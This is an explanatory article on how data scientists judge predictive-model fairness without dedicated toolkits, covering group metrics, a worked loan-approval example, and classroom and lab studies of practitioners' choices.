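# How data scientists judge whether a model is fair when they have no fairness tools

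## Choosing a model, and what it would mean for it to be fair

Banks, employers, hospitals and courts use predictive models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or bail. A predictive model is a program that estimates an unknown outcome, such as whether an applicant will repay a loan, from patterns in the records of earlier cases. Data scientists usually train several models, or could have, and choose one to use, a step called model selection. Two models can make almost the same number of mistakes but affect different people, so the choice matters to the people being assessed as well as to the organization using the model.

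Fairness toolkits such as Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 and Aequitas compute how a model's decisions and errors compare across groups of people, and some help to reduce the gaps. But many data scientists work without one, using ordinary software that reports how often a model is right overall. To learn what people in that position do about fairness, if anything, researchers have run classroom experiments and randomised trials, listened to practitioners think aloud, interviewed them, watched them at work, surveyed them and read their published code. Understanding those studies requires knowing how data scientists normally work and what the usual metrics measure.

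### From records to one model

Harrison, Hanson and Ur, in *Towards Supporting and Documenting Algorithmic Fairness in the Data Science Workflow*, describe model building as trial and error. The data scientist prepares the data, trains a model, looks at the results, then changes something and trains again. Eventually they pass a model on to whoever will use it. Suppose a bank wants a model that predicts whether loan applicants will repay.

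Someone has to choose what to predict and which records to use. The outcome column only approximates what the bank wants to know, and the approximation can be worse for some people than for others. Fairlearn's *Fairness in Machine Learning* mentions the cost of a patient's care as a common measure of how much the patient benefits. By that measure, a sick person who cannot get to a doctor appears to have little to gain from seeing one. Similarly, the bank knows whether people repaid only if it lent to them, so it has the least repayment data on the groups it used to refuse.

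The data scientist then cleans the data by removing duplicates, turning text into numbers, and filling in missing values or dropping the incomplete rows. If recent immigrants more often lack a credit history, dropping incomplete rows removes them from the data more often than other people. Harrison and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Friedler and colleagues found that both accuracy and fairness differed significantly depending on how they had prepared the data.

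Next the data scientist chooses the columns. Some may record a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or age on which law or policy restricts discrimination. Many people's first idea is to leave that column out. The view that a model is fair if it never receives the protected attribute is called fairness through unawareness, but other columns can act as proxies, variables that carry information about the attribute. *Fairkit, Fairkit, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Johnson, Bartola and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of savings, which correlate with age, and of names and US postcodes, which correlate with race.

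Data scientists then train models, usually with several algorithms. Logistic regression adds up weighted columns; a decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests; a random forest averages many trees. Each has adjustable settings, and the library uses defaults for any the user doesn't change. These settings can affect groups unevenly. If a setting stops a tree from making rules for fewer than 50 people, the model may miss a pattern that holds only in a small group. Most models also produce a probability, which a cut-off (commonly one half) turns into a yes or a no. If one group's applicants cluster just below the cut-off, a small shift in it affects them much more than everyone else.

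Last, the data scientist scores each candidate on cases not used in training and keeps the best. Which model is best depends on the measure used to score them.

### What the scores count

Almost all of the usual scores come from one small table, the confusion matrix, which sorts cases by what the model predicted and what really happened. Take "will repay" as the positive prediction, and assume that the bank approves everyone who gets it. Then there are true positives (TP, repayers whom the bank approves), false positives (FP, defaulters whom it approves), false negatives (FN, repayers whom it refuses) and true negatives (TN, defaulters whom it refuses). From these:

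- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN), the share of all cases that the model classifies correctly.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of approved applicants who repay.
- True positive rate, or recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of repayers who get a loan.
- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of defaulters who get a loan.

None of these mentions groups. A subgroup check means computing such results separately for each group, with or without a toolkit. A group fairness metric goes one step further and turns the comparison into a single number:

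- Disparate impact ratio = approval rate in the disadvantaged group / approval rate in the advantaged group, where the approval rate is (TP + FP) / everyone in the group. A value of 1 means equal rates. Demographic parity is the name for that equality.
- Equal opportunity gap = true positive rate in one group − true positive rate in the other. It compares only deserving cases, here the people who would repay.
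- Equalized odds is stricter and requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. To get one number, the toolkit Fairlearn takes the larger of the two differences, as Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* explains.

### Two models for one loan book

Suppose 1,000 people apply. Group A has 800 applicants, of whom 480 would repay, and Group B has 200, of whom 80 would repay. The bank has two candidate models.

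| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved (TP) | 432 | 40 | 408 | 68 |
| Defaulters approved (FP) | 48 | 12 | 48 | 18 |
| Repayers refused (FN) | 48 | 40 | 72 | 12 |
| Defaulters refused (TN) | 272 | 108 | 272 | 102 |
| Accuracy | 88% | 74% | 85% | 85% |
| Precision | 90% | 77% | 89% | 79% |
| Approval rate | 60% | 26% | 57% | 43% |
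| True positive rate | 90% | 50% | 85% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 15% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

Model 1 is right about 852 of 1,000 people and Model 2 about 850, so a data scientist who goes by accuracy keeps Model 1, though a new sample could easily reverse that two-person lead. Model 1 also turns down half of the people in group B who would have repaid, but only a tenth of those in group A. Its equal opportunity gap is therefore 40 points, compared with zero for Model 2.

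Overall accuracy hides this because group A makes up four fifths of the applicants. Model 1 is three points more accurate for group A, which outweighs being eleven points less accurate for group B. Under Model 2, 24 more creditworthy people in group A lose their loan, 28 more in group B gain one, and the bank lends to six more defaulters. Someone has to decide whether that is a good exchange, and choosing the model by overall accuracy skips that decision.

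So far Model 2 looks like the fair one, and it satisfies equalized odds. But its disparate impact ratio is 43% / 57%, or about 0.75, which is far better than Model 1's 0.43 but still well short of 1. A model that made no mistakes would have an even lower ratio than Model 2, 0.67, because it would approve 60% of group A and 40% of group B. When repayment rates differ between groups, treating repayers alike can conflict with approving groups at equal rates, and researchers have proved that some fairness criteria cannot all be met at once except in special cases.

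Which metric to rely on depends partly on how far one trusts the records. Relying on the equal opportunity gap means trusting the outcome column. Fairlearn's developers say demographic parity makes more sense if the data misrepresent the world or accurately describe an unjust one. A bank has much more reason to care about the 0.75 if it thinks group B's repayment record reflects decades of worse loan terms than if it thinks the record is sound.

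A ratio of 0.75 would also fail the "four-fifths rule", which many people use as a fairness threshold of 0.8. The rule comes from US federal employment law, where it helps to show that a case deserves a closer look. Fairlearn's developers say it has no validity outside that setting. Even in employment cases, passing the rule doesn't rule out a discrimination claim. Harrison and colleagues note that courts have allowed claims over differences of 1%.

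Group numbers can also mislead. In graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973, men had a better chance of acceptance than women overall. Fairlearn's guide recounts that when researchers looked at each department separately, only four of 85 showed bias against women, and six showed bias against men. Women had applied more to the departments that were hardest to get into. Splitting groups more finely helps, but it leaves fewer people in each group, and Group B has only 80 repayers to begin with. Making more comparisons also turns up more gaps by chance.

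### A real choice, and other ideas of fairness

Harrison and colleagues treat the dispute over COMPAS as a case of model selection. COMPAS is a program that US judges use to assess the risk that a defendant will commit further crimes. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that it had a higher false positive rate for black defendants than for white ones. (A false positive here is a defendant marked as high-risk who does not reoffend.) Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, answered that the program was about equally accurate for both groups. Harrison and colleagues imagine the company choosing between two models, one with equal accuracy but unequal false positive rates, and one with equal false positive rates but unequal accuracy. Nobody outside the company knows what alternatives it really had or why it chose as it did. Its published defence does not compare COMPAS with any other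 model it might have used.

Group metrics don't capture every idea of fairness. Individual fairness means that similar people get similar decisions, which requires an agreed measure of similarity. Process fairness means that a model uses only the columns that people, when surveyed, consider fair to use. Fairness through unawareness is also a test of a model's inputs. Such a test can miss a gap between groups. In the loan example, the table doesn't show whether either model received the group column, but Model 1's gap is 40 points either way.

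Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* that leaving the column out can even widen a gap. Suppose a short credit history signals risk in group A but in group B mostly reflects recent arrival in the country. A model that cannot tell the groups apart learns one rule for both, and with four times as many people in group A, that rule will mostly fit A's pattern. It will refuse many good borrowers in B. This is one reason Fairlearn's developers stress that "sensitive" does not mean "never use for prediction", though the law may still forbid using the column.

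### What the ordinary library reports

The standard Python library for this kind of work is scikit-learn. Its classifiers have a built-in score, usually accuracy, according to scikit-learn's *Metrics and scoring*. The tools that search automatically through many settings use this score unless the user names another. The many alternatives include precision, recall and several scores for predicted probabilities, but no group fairness metric.

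Scikit-learn's text report, *classification_report*, gives more detail, and someone could easily mistake it for a subgroup check. It prints precision, recall and a combination of the two "for each class". A class here is an outcome, so the report has one row for people who repaid and one for people who defaulted, but none for group B. The reports for the two loan models would be almost identical. At the default two decimal places, no entry differs by more than 0.01, and accuracy prints as 0.85 in both.

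Version 1.9 of scikit-learn, released in June 2026, does not change this. The release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.9* (2026), describe a new function that computes a metric at every possible cut-off. They also list a planned change to one logistic regression tool, whose default score will switch from accuracy to log loss, which grades the predicted probabilities. Both still pool everyone together. Users also would not find a fairness toolkit in the library's own list of add-ons. scikit-learn's *Related Projects* has headings for privacy and automated model building but none for fairness, and it does not list Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 or Aequitas.

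Anyone who has the group column can still check subgroups in a few lines of code, by running the ordinary recall function on the rows for group B and then on those for group A. Johnson and colleagues were right that scikit-learn offers measures of quality and none of fairness. But current versions can evaluate a model by several metrics at once, including ones the user writes, so their complaint that it uses only one at a time doesn't apply to them. Using group membership in an automated search used to be awkward because extra columns were hard to pass to the scoring step. Jalali, a developer of both scikit-learn and Fairlearn, said in the talk *scikit-learn and fairness, tools and challenges* that this difficulty had slowed the adoption of fairness tools. The library now has a mechanism for passing those columns, but it still doesn't prompt users to compare groups.

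Toolkits prompt data scientists to check for fairness and save them work. Fairlearn calculates scikit-learn's metrics for each group, along with the lowest and highest values and the difference and ratio between them. Its version of the disparate impact ratio always divides the lowest approval rate by the highest, so it never exceeds 1, whichever group is worse off. IBM's AI Fairness 360 offered more than 71 metrics and nine methods for reducing gaps when Deng and colleagues studied it. Aequitas runs a set of fairness tests and writes a report, but Harrison and colleagues objected that it covered only one model at a time, which is little help when choosing between two.

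### Three ways to have no tool

"No fairness tools" can mean three things. The data scientist may have no toolkit installed, because the employer has not approved one or a researcher running an experiment has withheld it. The data scientist may never have heard of the toolkits, even though they are free to download. Or the data may not record which group each person belongs to. Installing software or training people does not help in this last case, because Fairlearn's functions and subgroup checks done by hand both need the group column. A data scientist in Deng and colleagues' study said that datasets in Sweden do not commonly include race, and companies elsewhere often lack such data too. Someone who deletes the sex column for the sake of fairness also loses the ability to check whether the model treats women and men alike.

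Studies of practitioners cover different mixes of these situations, and each method shows only part of what people do. A randomized experiment can show what a tool or reminder changed by comparing people who get it with a control group that gets no tool, notice or reminder. But the task is short, the researchers usually supply tidy data with the group column in place, and nobody's loan depends on the result. Think-aloud sessions reveal people's reasons, but participants are observed and timed, and Deng and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may have hurried to finish on time. Interviews collect what people remember and are willing to tell about their work, and the people who agree to talk about fairness probably care about it more than most. Observation inside a company shows what people do unprompted, but only at that company. Surveys reach more people, but many don't finish them. Of the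 71 people who started the survey by Deng and colleagues, 21 completed it. Published code records what someone ran and kept, but not what they considered or checked elsewhere.

The researchers' instructions matter just as much. If they asked for a fair model and a participant never compared the groups, the participant either did not know how or thought something else was enough. If nobody mentioned fairness, the same omission shows only what people do by default. If the researchers reminded participants about fairness but gave them no tool, the omission suggests that the reminder was too weak or that the participant did not know how to act on it.

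## A classroom experiment on finding the fairest model with an ordinary library

Johnson and colleagues asked 54 students to find the fairest model they could. For a third of the assignment, the students had only scikit-learn. The experiment mainly tested fairkit-learn, the researchers' own fairness toolkit, but they also wanted to know how people reason about fairness without one. The students had to explain in writing why they picked each model.

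### The assignment

The students, 30 undergraduates and 24 graduates, came from an advanced software engineering course. They averaged about two years of Python experience, and one had worked in industry as a data scientist. Before the experiment, 26 of the 54 had used scikit-learn, the ordinary library, and one had used AI Fairness 360.

The homework had three tasks, each with its own dataset:

- COMPAS: records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The model predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The researchers treated white women as the advantaged group.
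- German credit: financial records of 1,000 people. The model predicts who is a credit risk. The advantaged group was men aged 25 or over.
- Adult census: records of 48,842 people from 1994. The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The advantaged group was white men.

Each student used scikit-learn for one task, AI Fairness 360 for another and fairkit-learn for a third. There were six groups of students, and each group used the tools in a different order. Johnson, Bartola and colleagues describe the students' notebooks on the study's web page, *Fairkit-learn*. Each notebook begins with a tutorial on its tool, followed by the task. The wording of the task left students to decide what "fair" meant, since they had to find the model they believed most accurate, then the one they believed most fair, then the one they believed best balanced the two.

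The students filled out a form describing each model, its scores and why they had selected it. Software also recorded the changes they made to their notebooks, so the researchers could sometimes check the answers against the code. The researchers sorted the reasons students gave for their "most fair" scikit-learn models into four categories: the student did not try to evaluate fairness, used a metric, used something other than a metric, or implemented a fairness metric.

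### Accuracy as a sign of fairness, and of unfairness

All the students named a model. Twenty-five of them used a metric to judge its fairness, and 21 of those used accuracy or a related metric. Eight of the 21 picked a model because it had the highest accuracy, while three thought a model with lower accuracy was more likely to be fair. Johnson and colleagues don't say how the other ten interpreted the metric.

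The eight felt that a more accurate model would handle bias better. This treats unfairness as a kind of mistake, so a model that misjudges fewer people should be less biased. The argument works for a model that never errs, at least for the equal opportunity gap, which is zero because the model approves every deserving applicant in both groups. When a model does make mistakes, fairness also depends on whom it misjudges. The bank's more accurate loan model was the one that turned away half of group B's good borrowers. The argument also assumes that the records are correct, but if they reflect past discrimination, a model can score well by reproducing it.

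The three who did the opposite felt that they had to sacrifice accuracy to help guarantee fairness. They were also partly right, since forcing a model to treat groups more equally often does reduce its accuracy. But even if fairness always reduced accuracy, a less accurate model wouldn't necessarily be fairer. It may be inaccurate because someone chose bad settings for it, and its extra mistakes may fall on the group that was already worse off. Anyone who consistently followed the rule that less accurate models are fairer would also have to pick the least accurate model they had trained.

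The order of the questions may have encouraged both habits. Students looked for the most accurate model just before they looked for the fairest, so they probably had a list of accuracy scores in front of them. Asking separately for the "most fair" model also suggests that it should be a different one, which may have nudged some students towards a lower score. The study can't separate the effect of such hints from that of beliefs the students already held.

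### Educated guesses and home-made metrics

Fifteen students said they had made an "educated guess". They justified the guess with accuracy scores, outside reading, what they knew about how different kinds of model work, or a mixture of these. Some used no metric.

Two of the fifteen relied on models they had evaluated with fairkit-learn or AI Fairness 360 in an earlier task. For example, someone who had seen one algorithm produce fairer models on the COMPAS data might choose it again for the credit data. This is better than nothing, but Johnson and colleagues warn that an algorithm that produces fair models on one dataset may produce biased ones on another.

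Another two students judged the fairest model to be the one that reached the highest accuracy in the shortest time. The researchers give no further reasoning for this. Training time doesn't measure how a model treats different groups, so these students may have picked the model that seemed best overall and called it fair.

Some students made assumptions about the data, such as how well distributed they were. They presumably reasoned that a model learns its biases from its data, so balanced data should produce a fair model. Looking at the data can reveal that a group is barely represented, but it doesn't help much with choosing between models, because all the candidates for a task were trained on the same dataset.

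A smaller number of students went beyond accuracy and guesswork. Seven created their own metrics, but Johnson and colleagues don't give the formulas, so it isn't clear how many of these compared groups. Two students used FairML, a tool that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's predictions. It can show that a model relies heavily on race or sex, but a model that barely uses either can still refuse one group far more often than another. Only four students used what the researchers regarded as fairness metrics.

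Four students either could not find a model they felt was fair or could not say why theirs should count as fair. On the COMPAS task, two could not work out how to reason about fairness at all. When asked on the form for a reason, one student wrote "not applicable".

These counts overlap, so they can't be added up. A student who guessed based on an accuracy score could belong under both headings, and the four students with fairness metrics may be the four of the 25 who are not among the 21. The researchers also don't say whether the 25 include the seven home-made metrics. Participants did use accuracy "most often", as the researchers report, but those 21 students were 39% of the class, and the eight known to have equated higher accuracy with fairness were 15%.

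Going by these counts, at most about a quarter of the students (13 of 54) compared groups. That figure assumes that the four with fairness metrics, the seven with home-made ones and the two with FairML were all different people, and that all of them compared groups in some way. Judging by the reasons they gave, the other three quarters picked a "most fair" model without looking at how it treated anybody in particular.

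### How fair the chosen models were

Johnson and colleagues also calculated four group fairness metrics and accuracy for each model the students picked and for scikit-learn's models with default settings. They then averaged the scores across the three datasets. The parity gap in the table is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. The average odds gap is the mean of the difference in true positive rates and the difference in false positive rates. The best value is 0 for all three gaps and 1 for the disparate impact ratio.

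| Models | Average odds gap | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Disparate impact ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, default settings | 0.173 | 0.221 | 0.150 | 0.555 | 0.741 |
| scikit-learn, picked as most fair | 0.163 | 0.213 | 0.154 | 0.570 | 0.734 |
| scikit-learn, picked as best balance | 0.190 | 0.242 | 0.171 | 0.533 | 0.747 |
| AI Fairness 360, picked as most fair | 0.079 | 0.200 | 0.061 | 0.814 | 0.816 |
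| AI Fairness 360, picked as best balance | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.076 | 0.820 | 0.822 |
| fairkit-learn, picked as most fair | 0.116 | 0.225 | 0.093 | 0.725 | 0.788 |
| fairkit-learn, picked as best balance | 0.086 | 0.229 | 0.070 | 0.829 | 0.815 |

The first two rows are almost the same. The models that students picked when using scikit-learn to look for the fairest one had an average disparate impact ratio of 0.570, compared with 0.555 for the default models. If 60 of every 100 people in the advantaged group get a favourable decision, a ratio of 0.555 means that about 33 of every 100 in the other group get one, and a ratio of 0.570 means about 34. Two of the gaps shrank by a hundredth or less, and the equal opportunity gap grew slightly. Accuracy fell from 0.741 to 0.734.

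The models that students picked with scikit-learn for the best balance were slightly less fair than the defaults on all four metrics, but their accuracy was 0.006 higher. The scikit-learn models they picked as "most fair" were a little fairer on every metric than the best-balance models and a little less accurate. So asking for fairness may have moved students' choices in the right direction, but only slightly.

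This is based on averages, and no one tested it. Johnson and colleagues compared the default models with those students picked using fairkit-learn, but not with those they picked using scikit-learn. With 54 picks spread over three very different datasets, chance could easily account for differences this small.

The students may have changed the default settings even though their average is similar to the default one. The default row averages several algorithms, so it is roughly what someone would get by choosing an algorithm at random and changing nothing. Students could match it by doing that, or if some found much fairer models while others, following the opposite theory about accuracy, found much less fair ones. The researchers say that some participants found reasonably fair models with scikit-learn, but they don't break the scores down by type of reasoning, so it is unclear whether these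 were the students who built their own metrics.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that improvised reasoning about fairness may be no better, and possibly worse, than not evaluating fairness at all. On these averages, it did about as well as the defaults. It could still do harm, because someone who has given a reason for calling a model fair may feel less need to check it.

The table's figures come from the 2020 preprint. In the 2023 version, published in the *EURO Journal on Decision Processes*, Johnson and colleagues report the same participants, counts of reasons and headline improvements. They add a 95% confidence interval to each average to show its precision. They also use the term "engineers", which suits a software engineering class better than the preprint's usual "data scientists".

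### What changed when students had a fairness tool

With either fairness tool, students picked models that were more accurate and, on most metrics, much fairer than those they picked with scikit-learn. Johnson and Brun (2022) describe how one of the tools, fairkit-learn, helps with the search. The user lists algorithms, settings, cut-offs and metrics, and the software trains every combination. It then plots only the models that no other candidate beats on one chosen metric without losing on the other. In their COMPAS example, the software trained about 80 models and showed seven. Going from 68% to 63% accuracy in that plot raised the disparate impact ratio from 0.45 to 0.69. A student with scikit-learn could have trained many of the same models, but would have had to write extra code to see this trade-off.

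In the "most fair" task, the models students picked with AI Fairness 360 were fairer on all four metrics, and more accurate, than those picked with fairkit-learn. In the "best balance" task, the fairkit-learn models were slightly fairer and the AI Fairness 360 models slightly more accurate. Oddly, the fairkit-learn models that students picked for balance were more accurate than the ones they picked as most fair, and also fairer on three of the four metrics. Some students may have had a different metric in mind, since "most fair" has no single meaning. But Johnson and colleagues concede in the 2023 version that people using fairkit-learn sometimes failed to select the fairest model.

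Johnson and colleagues write that the fairkit-learn picks outperformed the default models on all the metrics they considered, and the 2023 version repeats this. But in their preprint's table, the fairkit-learn picks had larger parity gaps than the defaults. The average gap was 0.221 for the defaults, and 0.225 and 0.229 for the two sets of fairkit-learn picks. The students who looked for the fairest model with plain scikit-learn got 0.213.

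The disparate impact ratio improved a lot while the parity gap didn't, which is possible because the ratio divides the two groups' approval rates and the gap subtracts them. Approving 40% of one group and 20% of another gives a gap of 20 points and a ratio of 0.5. Approving 80% and 60% gives the same gap but a ratio of 0.75. The tools may have led students to models that gave more favourable decisions to everyone, though averages over three datasets aren't enough to confirm it. Either way, someone who cares about equal approval rates could reasonably ask how much fairer the models had become.

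In the abstract, Johnson and colleagues say that fairkit-learn users can select models "up to 67% more fair and 10% more accurate" than they would probably train with scikit-learn. The 10% matches the rise in average accuracy from 0.741 to 0.815, but the 67% doesn't follow from the averages. The largest proportional drop in any gap from scikit-learn to fairkit-learn on the same request is 59%, in the equal opportunity gap for the "best balance" picks. The 67% may come from a single dataset, since the abstract says "up to".

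The rise in accuracy is more surprising than the rise in fairness. In the 2023 version, Johnson and colleagues point out that people rarely find the most accurate model possible. Someone who also has to think about fairness tries more algorithms and settings, and may come across a more accurate model. Training algorithms don't find perfect solutions either, so an extra constraint may help them in a similar way. Fairness and accuracy can also go together, since a bank that refuses loans to women who would have repaid them is treating those women unfairly and predicting inaccurately.

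Automated searching can't be the whole explanation, because AI Fairness 360 had no built-in search and its users reached the same accuracy as fairkit-learn's. The scikit-learn results do fit the idea that people stop looking too soon. When a student with scikit-learn chose "the highest accuracy", it was the highest among only the models they had tried, and the other students' scores suggest that better ones were available.

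These explanations also make the eight students who trusted higher accuracy seem less confused. Johnson and colleagues still describe accuracy and fairness as opposing forces in the three datasets, and they list using one as a substitute for the other among students' misconceptions. But their averages show that the more accurate models were also fairer on most metrics when compared between tools, although within scikit-learn the slightly more accurate picks were slightly less fair. Testing how well accuracy indicates fairness would require many models trained and scored under the same conditions, which a table of students' choices doesn't provide.

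### How much the results say about working data scientists

The biggest problem with the scikit-learn answers is that many of the students had already used a fairness tool. If the six groups were equal in size, 18 students started with scikit-learn and the other 36 came to it after AI Fairness 360, fairkit-learn or both. Those 36 had just worked through a tutorial on software that calculates fairness metrics. Two students said they based their guesses on what they had learned there, and some of the home-made metrics may have come from there too. Johnson and colleagues rotated the tools to even out learning effects, which is reasonable for comparing toolkits. The 18 who started with scikit-learn would be a better sample for studying how people reason without toolkits, but the researchers don't report their answers separately. People who have never seen a fairness tool probably compare groups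 even less often than this class did.

All the students also had to name a "most fair" model and defend it, so the study can't show how many would have thought about fairness if nobody had raised it.

Inexperience might have the opposite effect. More than half the class was new to scikit-learn, and a student who is still learning how to train a model may not manage to write a subgroup check even if they think of it. A professional could write one in minutes, but would still have to think of it. To justify using students, the 2023 version cites earlier research in which they often behaved much like professionals on programming tasks. That is some reassurance about the coding, but Zhao, Gal and Krishnan (2024), in *A System for Quantifying Data Science Workflows with Fine-Grained Procedural Logging*, recorded the code that students and four experts ran while building models to predict flight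 delays, and found the experts faster and more concise. It is also unclear whether people who code alike judge fairness alike, since professionals may have colleagues, lawyers and company rules to consult, while the students had only a notebook, some links and a deadline. Johnson and colleagues themselves note that domain experts usually understand what fairness requires in their field and need to explain it to the engineers.

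The comparison with default models rests on a guess about normal practice. In the preprint, Johnson and colleagues assumed that few data scientists do much tuning (adjusting a model's settings). They cited research showing that data scientists find tuning difficult, but that research doesn't show that they skip it. The 2023 version drops the assumption and says only that it is unclear how often engineers change the defaults.

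The experiment also can't show which part of a fairness tool made the difference. Compared with plain scikit-learn, AI Fairness 360 gave students a way to measure gaps between groups, algorithms for reducing them, and a tutorial on both. Fairkit-learn added the search and the plot. No students had scikit-learn plus only a printout of each model's results by group. Testing that combination would have helped show whether the scikit-learn students' main problem was that they couldn't see the gaps, or whether they also lacked the means to close them.

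The study's ranking of the tools is less useful now because the toolkits have changed. Fairlearn added visualisations after Johnson and colleagues ran the study. As of June 2026, Fairlearn's latest release was from that month and AI Fairness 360's was from April 2024, according to Fairlearn's *Frequently asked questions*. The answers that students gave with scikit-learn alone remain more relevant, because the library still doesn't offer a group fairness metric.

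## Laboratory experiments in which nobody mentions fairness

In *JupyterLab in Retrograde*, Harrison, Bryson and colleagues (2024) asked 51 data scientists for a good model, as an employer might, rather than the fair model the students were looking for. The loan data they provided had several fairness problems built in. (Harrison and Ur also co-wrote the account of model building as trial and error.) The team's add-on, Retrograde, displays notices about possible fairness problems while someone works in JupyterLab, a program for writing and running code in short blocks. A third of the participants never saw a notice, and this control group shows what people did when nobody raised the subject of fairness.

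### A loan dataset with built-in problems

Participants played the role of a data scientist building a model that would approve or refuse loans with "no human oversight or intervention". The researchers asked them to take as much care as they would at work and to produce the best model, without saying whether "best" meant accurate, fair or something else. The task took about two hours and paid $80. After each stage participants described what they had done, and after cleaning the data they listed any problems they had found. They could have brought up fairness at any of these points, but the researchers didn't ask about it until participants had submitted a final model.

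Of 4,771 people who filled in a screening survey on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, 207 qualified and 42 finished the task. Another nine participants came from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Nearly all of the 51 had a degree or job in computing. They included a data scientist at a Fortune 500 company and hobbyists who had built trading bots, so as a group they were closer to working data scientists than the students were. Harrison and colleagues add that the participants were not necessarily the kind of experts who lead machine learning teams at major companies.

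The researchers made up the data because they also wanted to watch participants clean it, and the well-known datasets have already been cleaned. They modelled the data on a large US city with a history of redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods. An applicant's demographics influenced their income, ZIP code and type of loan. A fixed rule then approved or refused each loan without using race or gender, but it still approved 60% of white applicants and only 13% of Black applicants.

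That is a disparate impact ratio of about 0.22. The outcome column recorded whether the lender approved the loan, not whether the borrower repaid it, so a perfectly accurate model would reproduce that ratio. Leaving out race and gender couldn't remove the disparity either, because the lender's rule had never used them.

There were other traps:

- Missing incomes: women whose loans the lender had approved often had no income recorded. Suppose the lender approved 40 of 100 women and half of those 40 lack an income. Deleting the incomplete rows leaves 20 approved women out of 80, so the approval rate for women drops from 40% to 25%.
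- Inconsistent labels: Black applicants appeared as "black", "Black" and "African-American". Anyone comparing racial groups would have found three groups where there should have been one.
- Clutter: some rows appeared twice, and one column had an obscure name and a description that barely explained it.

Nobody could ignore the missing values entirely, because most scikit-learn models refuse to train on data with gaps.

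The researchers randomly assigned 17 people to each of three arms. The first arm got no notices. The second got notices throughout the task. These participants first saw a list of columns that might be off limits, such as race and gender, and a warning if missing values were linked to a protected attribute. They then saw a list of possible proxies. When they scored a model, they also saw its precision, recall and error rates for each group, and how small changes to an applicant's details would alter the predictions. The third arm got all the notices together near the end, when participants were choosing their final model but could still change earlier steps. Most fairness toolkits are also used at this point, since they evaluate a model that someone has already trained.

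### What people did by default

The table counts the people in each arm who took each step.

| Step (17 people per arm) | No notices | Notices throughout | Notices at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used race or gender as a predictor | 12 | 5 | 11 |
| Used ZIP code as a predictor | 9 | 8 | 11 |
| Deleted rows with missing values | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Filled in missing values | 5 | 8 | 6 |
| Merged inconsistent labels | 8 | 5 | 7 |

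Without notices, 12 of 17 people built a final model that used race or gender to decide who got a loan. Harrison and colleagues conclude that participants by default used whatever data they had for prediction, without first considering whether that was appropriate. Seven people in this arm described race or gender as a useful predictor. Race did strongly predict what this lender would have decided, but a lender that based its decisions on race would normally count as discriminating.

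So most of this group didn't even try fairness through unawareness. The five who left out both columns may have done so for reasons other than fairness. Race and gender come as text, which most scikit-learn models can't use until someone converts it into numbers, and dropping a column is less work.

Fifteen of the 17 people deleted rows with missing values, which takes a single short command. Five filled in missing values, for example with an estimate. At least three must therefore have done both, perhaps by filling the gaps in one column and then deleting the rows that still had gaps. Whether deleting rows does harm depends on the data, and here the researchers had set up the data so that deletion would remove successful women.

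Proxies got even less attention. Nine people without notices used ZIP code, but only two of the 17 mentioned proxies, or the link between ZIP codes and race, anywhere in their survey answers. The notices hardly changed how many people used ZIP code, but they got people to think about it. One participant who saw them throughout wrote that the model didn't use race or gender directly but that income and ZIP code might be correlated with them. Another, who saw them at the end, removed the length of the loan as a possible proxy but kept its size, because it seemed hard to judge a loan without it.

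Only five of the people with notices throughout merged the inconsistent labels, so they look worse on that row of the table. But those labels were all in the race column, and people who had already dropped that column had no reason to tidy it.

### Nobody compared the groups

Harrison and colleagues searched the notebooks of the 34 people who got no notices or got them only at the end for analyses that Retrograde would have done for them. None of the 34 had calculated a model's results by group. Five had used a confusion matrix or a metric such as F1, but only for all applicants together.

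Participants mostly looked for problems that would stop the code from running or lower the overall score. Almost everyone checked for missing values, but nobody tested whether these were more common in some groups than in others. One person pulled up all the rows with no income, which might have revealed the pattern to a close reader. Eight looked at how columns related to each other, which is a way to find proxies, and one of them included gender in plots that came close to what the notice would have shown. Five examined which columns mattered most to the model's predictions.

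The evidence on subgroup checks is a little weaker than the figure of 34 suggests. People who got their notices at the end received the group-by-group results at about the same stage as people who got notices throughout, so they had little reason to calculate those numbers by hand. Only the 17 people who got no notices had the whole task to think of checking subgroups themselves.

Zero out of 17 is still some evidence that few data scientists check subgroups without prompting. If one in six did, a random sample of 17 would include none of them only about 5% of the time. These 17 were not a random sample of the profession, but *Evaluating Behavior Change Interventions for Responsible Data Science* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result from another small study. In the trial's control sessions, all 12 experienced data scientists looked at their model's overall results and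 none checked it for bias.

A few of the students compared groups when asked for the fairest model. The data scientists without notices had more experience and a race column in their data, but nobody had asked them about fairness. One participant who saw notices throughout learned from them that a model did badly for some races, and went back to improve it. Without the notices, this participant would have missed the problem because "it didn't appear in the sklearn metrics". This fits the simplest explanation, that people look at the numbers the library prints.

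### Seeing a problem and leaving it in

In the arm without notices, seven of the 17 people described the use of race or gender as problematic somewhere in their answers. Since 12 used one or both, at least two must have used columns that they themselves called a problem. It is less clear when they came to that view, because the final survey asked directly about fairness and Harrison and colleagues don't say how many people had raised the issue before then.

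The clearest examples come from people who did see notices. One participant knew that the protected columns were a problem but kept them because they improved accuracy. Another, who got the notices at the end, had seen that shockingly few Black applicants got loans and wondered whether lower incomes explained it. This participant still used race in the final model and, when asked whether it was biased, replied, "It makes decisions using race & sex so that can't be exactly fair."

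Harrison and colleagues describe this as provisional decisions becoming permanent. People without early notices tended to start with as much data as possible and put off deciding what belonged in the model. That is a reasonable way to explore a dataset, but once a model works, removing a column means retraining the model and perhaps accepting a lower score, and nobody is required to do it.

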